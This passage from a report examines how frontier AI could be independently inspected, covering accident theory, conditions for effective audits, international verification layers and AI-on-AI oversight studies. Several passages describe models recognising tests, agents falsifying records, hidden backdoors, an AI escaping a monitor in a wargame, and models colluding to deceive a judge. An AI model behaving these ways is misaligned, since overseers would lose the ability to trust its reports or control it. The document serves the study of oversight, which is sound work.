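The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines point to another shortage, of expertise beyond cybersecurity. A proper evaluation may also need experts in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and auditors should examine incentives inside the company too. California's recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. That leaves out a hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants. Experts who worked on the recommendations reply that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risks will make it easier to test for other harms later. Licensing and independence rules could plausibly be reused, but a specialist in cyberattacks would not know how to audit a hiring tool.

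### Are the tests good enough?

Even a well-funded, independent inspector is limited by the available tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable when testing moves from single models to groups of agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to generalize results beyond the settings tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test them when they think someone is watching.

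Conrad Stosz of Transluce answers that evaluations are still among the best evidence about whether a model is safe. Mallen also thinks evaluations have produced some reassuring results, including fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal. Regulators could use such evidence but should treat it as provisional and repeat the tests on each new model.

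Inspectors can also do much of their work without better tests. They can check whether the company ran the tests it reported, whether staff responded to alerts, and whether the model on sale is the one they examined. Evaluation science is too weak for a passed audit to prove that a model is safe, but that doesn't justify leaving these checks to the company.

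## Comparative studies: the conditions that inspection needs

Researchers have compared industries to find out why outside inspection works better in some than in others. Sociologists had already asked whether anyone can keep certain technologies safe at all.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These technologies have complex interactions, so small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so each step sets off the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency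 supply, so the core overheated.

Perrow thought extra safety devices could make things worse, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. He also saw a conflict in managing such systems, because people on the spot need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central procedures. He wanted society to give up nuclear power but keep airliners.

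In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could call off a landing. Crews trained constantly, several people watched each operation, and officers praised sailors who reported their own mistakes. Crews eased Perrow's conflict by following procedure in normal conditions and deferring to whoever knew most when something went wrong.

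Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At an airbase in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better, partly because the military had often explained away its close calls instead of learning from them.

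Neither theory predicts how often accidents will happen, and La Porte's group chose to study organisations that were already successful. But both imply that inspectors should examine how the parts of a system interact and be told about near misses. The Hugging Face attack had the complex interactions Perrow described, because about 1,200 agents were exchanging notes. It wasn't tightly coupled, because OpenAI had weeks of warnings and could have paused the run. An agent that trades shares or controls a power grid would leave its operators much less time to intervene.

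### Eight conditions

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared 13 audit schemes, from organic food labels to nursing homes, and reviewed the evidence on what makes them work. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, named six requirements for outside scrutiny of AI: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. These mostly describe the inspectors and their work. The record of other industries suggests that the inspected system matters too, as does what happens after the inspection. Together, this research supports eight conditions:

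1. Inspectors need a checkable claim, so that two of them looking at the same evidence will reach the same answer. Raji and colleagues suggest replacing "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular section of housing law.
2. They need enough access to see evidence that the company did not select. One study of factory audits by the accounting firm PwC found that they missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews.
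3. They need independence, so that an unwelcome finding costs them nothing. The Gujarat experiment tested this for payment and selection, but familiarity matters too. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before.
4. They need competence, because an untrained inspector can miss a fault in plain sight. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.
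5. The design must change more slowly than inspectors can check it. Otherwise their findings describe something that people no longer use.
6. Inspectors need feedback from failures to learn what their checks miss. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes would do at later inspections.
7. Someone needs the power to stop use, so that a company can't simply ignore a bad result. Repeated audits found that Facebook's system still discriminated in showing job and housing adverts after the company had said it would stop.
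8. The system must not be able to defeat the test. An inspection samples behaviour in order to predict the rest, and the prediction fails if the system behaves differently for inspectors. At 205 English hospitals, patients reported cleaner wards during periods when inspections took place.

Raji and colleagues point out that these features may depend on one another, so access might help only if the auditor is also independent. Nobody has measured how much each feature contributes. The ratings below are therefore judgements based on the record of each field.

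| Condition | Aviation | Financial audit | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | Strong: written objectives for each level of danger | Strong: detailed accounting rules | Partial: inspectors can measure refusals but not rule out a hidden objective |
| Sufficient access | Partial: authorities can demand records, but Boeing held back changes to the 737 MAX | Strong: auditors see the books and can refuse a clean opinion if a company withholds them | Partial: each company negotiates its own terms |
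| Independence | Partial: manufacturers pay many of the staff who approve designs | Partial: companies choose and pay their auditors | Weak: most inspectors need an invitation to return |
| Competence | Strong: established training, though authorities are short of staff | Partial: formal qualifications, but inspectors still find many audits with too little evidence | Weak: few evaluators and no accepted qualification |
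| Slow change | Strong: designs stay in service for decades | Strong: a past year's transactions are fixed | Weak: companies replace models within months |
| Feedback from failures | Strong: mandatory accident reports and records of flight hours | Partial: most large frauds may never come to light | Weak: few disclosed incidents and no count of agent runs |
| Power to stop use | Strong: authorities can ground a fleet | Partial: regulators can suspend trading in a company's shares, but usually after the damage | Partial: the EU can order a model's withdrawal, but most American rules give no such power |
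| Cannot defeat the test | Strong: an ordinary aircraft can't recognise a test flight | Partial: managers can prepare for an audit or forge records | Weak: some models recognise tests, and some agents have falsified records |

Aviation also shows that a field can do well on most conditions and still fail badly on one, as it did on access with the MAX.

### Public or private inspectors

Governments can inspect directly or leave the work to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing schemes in the United States to see when public bodies do more. Public bodies were more involved where a failure could badly harm outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where checking was expensive and where it exposed sensitive information. Nuclear cybersecurity was one such case. Private auditors did more where there were many products or companies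 to check, as with radio equipment and company accounts.

On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals or reveal dangerous abilities. Private auditors could handle company governance, security and simpler tests, with the government checking their work. A public inspectorate might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

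Stein and colleagues didn't measure how effective the schemes were, so the pattern they found shows what governments tend to do rather than what works best. They also describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aviation safety, but the FAA delegates most of its certification work, so the person doing an officially public inspection may be a company employee.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues doubted that governments could build enough expertise soon. They preferred accredited private auditors, chosen by a regulator or paid from a central fund, and overseen by a public board. They found little evidence that stricter state licensing improves quality. Studies of accountants found no meaningful effect, and tougher licensing of dentists did not improve patients' teeth. These findings are a reason to test inspectors on real tasks instead of relying on a licence.

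### Which gaps can close, and how

Money and law could do most to improve access, independence, competence, feedback and the power to stop use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund that chooses and pays the inspectors. American drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products since 1992. Under the proposal, a separate body would license inspectors and review their work, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld evidence, the inspector could report that there was too little to reach a conclusion, rather than having to pass the company.

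Kalkar and colleagues' plan also covers organisations that buy AI rather than build it. A hospital, for example, can't show an inspector records that only its supplier holds. Auditors of Michigan's unemployment agency struggled because the agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own system. The plan would require developers to share such information with inspectors, under security rules. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that evaluate AI and could benefit from compulsory inspection, but the problem they describe is real.

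Researchers still need to find reliable ways for inspectors to check that a model has no hidden objective and to design tests that it can't recognise. Kalkar and colleagues want evidence that each method can support the claims people base on it. America's nuclear regulator seeks similar evidence when it compares computer models of reactor accidents with experiments. A standards body could require the checks that already work and add others as researchers validate them. Reuel and colleagues list verifying a model's properties and verifying systems that keep changing as open problems, but don't claim that all such problems have solutions.

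The pace of change is harder to fix with money. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. If a thorough inspection took 12 weeks and a company released a new model every eight, each report would describe a model the company had already replaced. More inspectors could shorten the work, and automatic monitoring could catch some changes, but observing three months of real use would still take three months. The company would have to release models less often, or keep new ones out of the riskiest uses until inspectors had finished.

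*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automating that research could narrow the gap by giving staff better monitoring tools, or widen it by increasing the need for oversight. A company may have enough staff and tools to oversee the work but decide not to bear the cost. If the gap keeps widening after a company has hired people and bought tools, the remaining way to close it is to slow development.

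### When the inspected party is a rival state

No court or regulator can force a rival state to open its data centres. Two governments might still agree to limit dangerous AI if each could check that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, divides this checking into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the work a state declares follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

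Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the chips' supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
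| Analog sensors | Meters record signs of activity, such as electricity use, while trusted computers repeat part of the declared work | The method has unsolved technical problems and needs separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie without detection |
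| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors would use the sensors, for example, to measure a data centre's electricity use and estimate how much computing it had done. If the declared projects accounted for only 80% of that computing, the state would have to explain the rest. Inspectors would also repeat random parts of the declared training to confirm that it produced the declared model.

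Baker and colleagues say that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that the six would be largely independent. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and all six were fully independent, they would all miss it only 1.6% of the time. But a state that frightens its engineers into silence could weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If those two layers always failed together, the chance of missing a violation would double to about 3%.

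The layers that use staff and intelligence agencies could start soonest. States could probably evade the layers that rely on chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so it would miss smaller ones. It can establish that a state followed a technical rule, but not that the rule prevents the danger. If the rule requires a test that models can recognise, both states could comply and still release a dangerous model.

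An agreement needs some equivalent of the power to stop use. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. The other side could then respond before it had proof, though its strongest response might be to leave the agreement.

### When AI inspects AI

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so inspectors already use AI to help, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. Relying on AI this way becomes riskier when the inspected model is more capable than the one checking it.

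Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this problem with four games between an AI overseer and an AI opponent. They rated the models with Elo, a rating system from chess in which a player 400 points behind has about a 9% chance of winning. They measured general ability with scores based on people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer. They then worked out how skill at each game rose with general ability, and estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

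| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two models arguing opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Success generally fell further as the gap grew. Debate's 51.7% success rate was much higher than the other games' rates but barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

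The games also differed in who gained from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, more capable overseers did better, while more capable opponents gained little or nothing. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more, but this was because they wrote more backdoors that worked, not because those backdoors were harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues also studied a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final opponent is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. The effect of a chain then depends on whether the game favours the overseer:

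| Overseer's advantage against an equally capable opponent | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |

A chain helps in this example only if the overseer has the easier task. Even a reliable chain can fail if a company uses it often enough. If each use carried a 1% chance of permanently losing control of a model, and a company used a chain once a month, the chance of still being in control would fall below half in under six years.

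These figures don't predict the results of real inspections, because the researchers told the models to act as opponents, the models are now old, and another model judged the escapes in Wargames. Real backdoors can also spread across many files. The lasting lesson is that an inspector should choose tasks where checking is easier than deceiving, such as checking a mathematical proof.

Inspectors also need to measure how much an AI checker misses. Kalkar and colleagues describe how forensic laboratories can slip test cases into routine work, so that examiners don't know which cases are tests. An inspector could similarly hide known faults among the records that an AI checker reads. If the checker found all of 300 randomly chosen faults, the inspector could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 faults of that type. The inspector would learn little about how well it finds faults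 that nobody knew how to plant, and a checker that recognised the planted faults could defeat this test as well.

The checker should come from a different developer where possible, and should have no private way to communicate with the model it checks. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models in a debate might cooperate to deceive the judge. Models from different developers can still miss the same problems, so people still need to examine a random sample of the records, including those the checker passed.

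People can check a model's answers faster if the model shows its evidence. *The Checking Problem*, a small study of office work, found that having models reread and correct their own answers took about twice as long as having them only cite sources, and did not improve accuracy. When models had to cite sources and state their confidence, reviewers could in principle skip about half of the output, and errors stayed within the 1% limit in 17 of 20 cases. An inspector should rely more on the citations than on the stated confidence, because a person can look up a cited passage in a log, whereas a deceptive model could claim any level of confidence.
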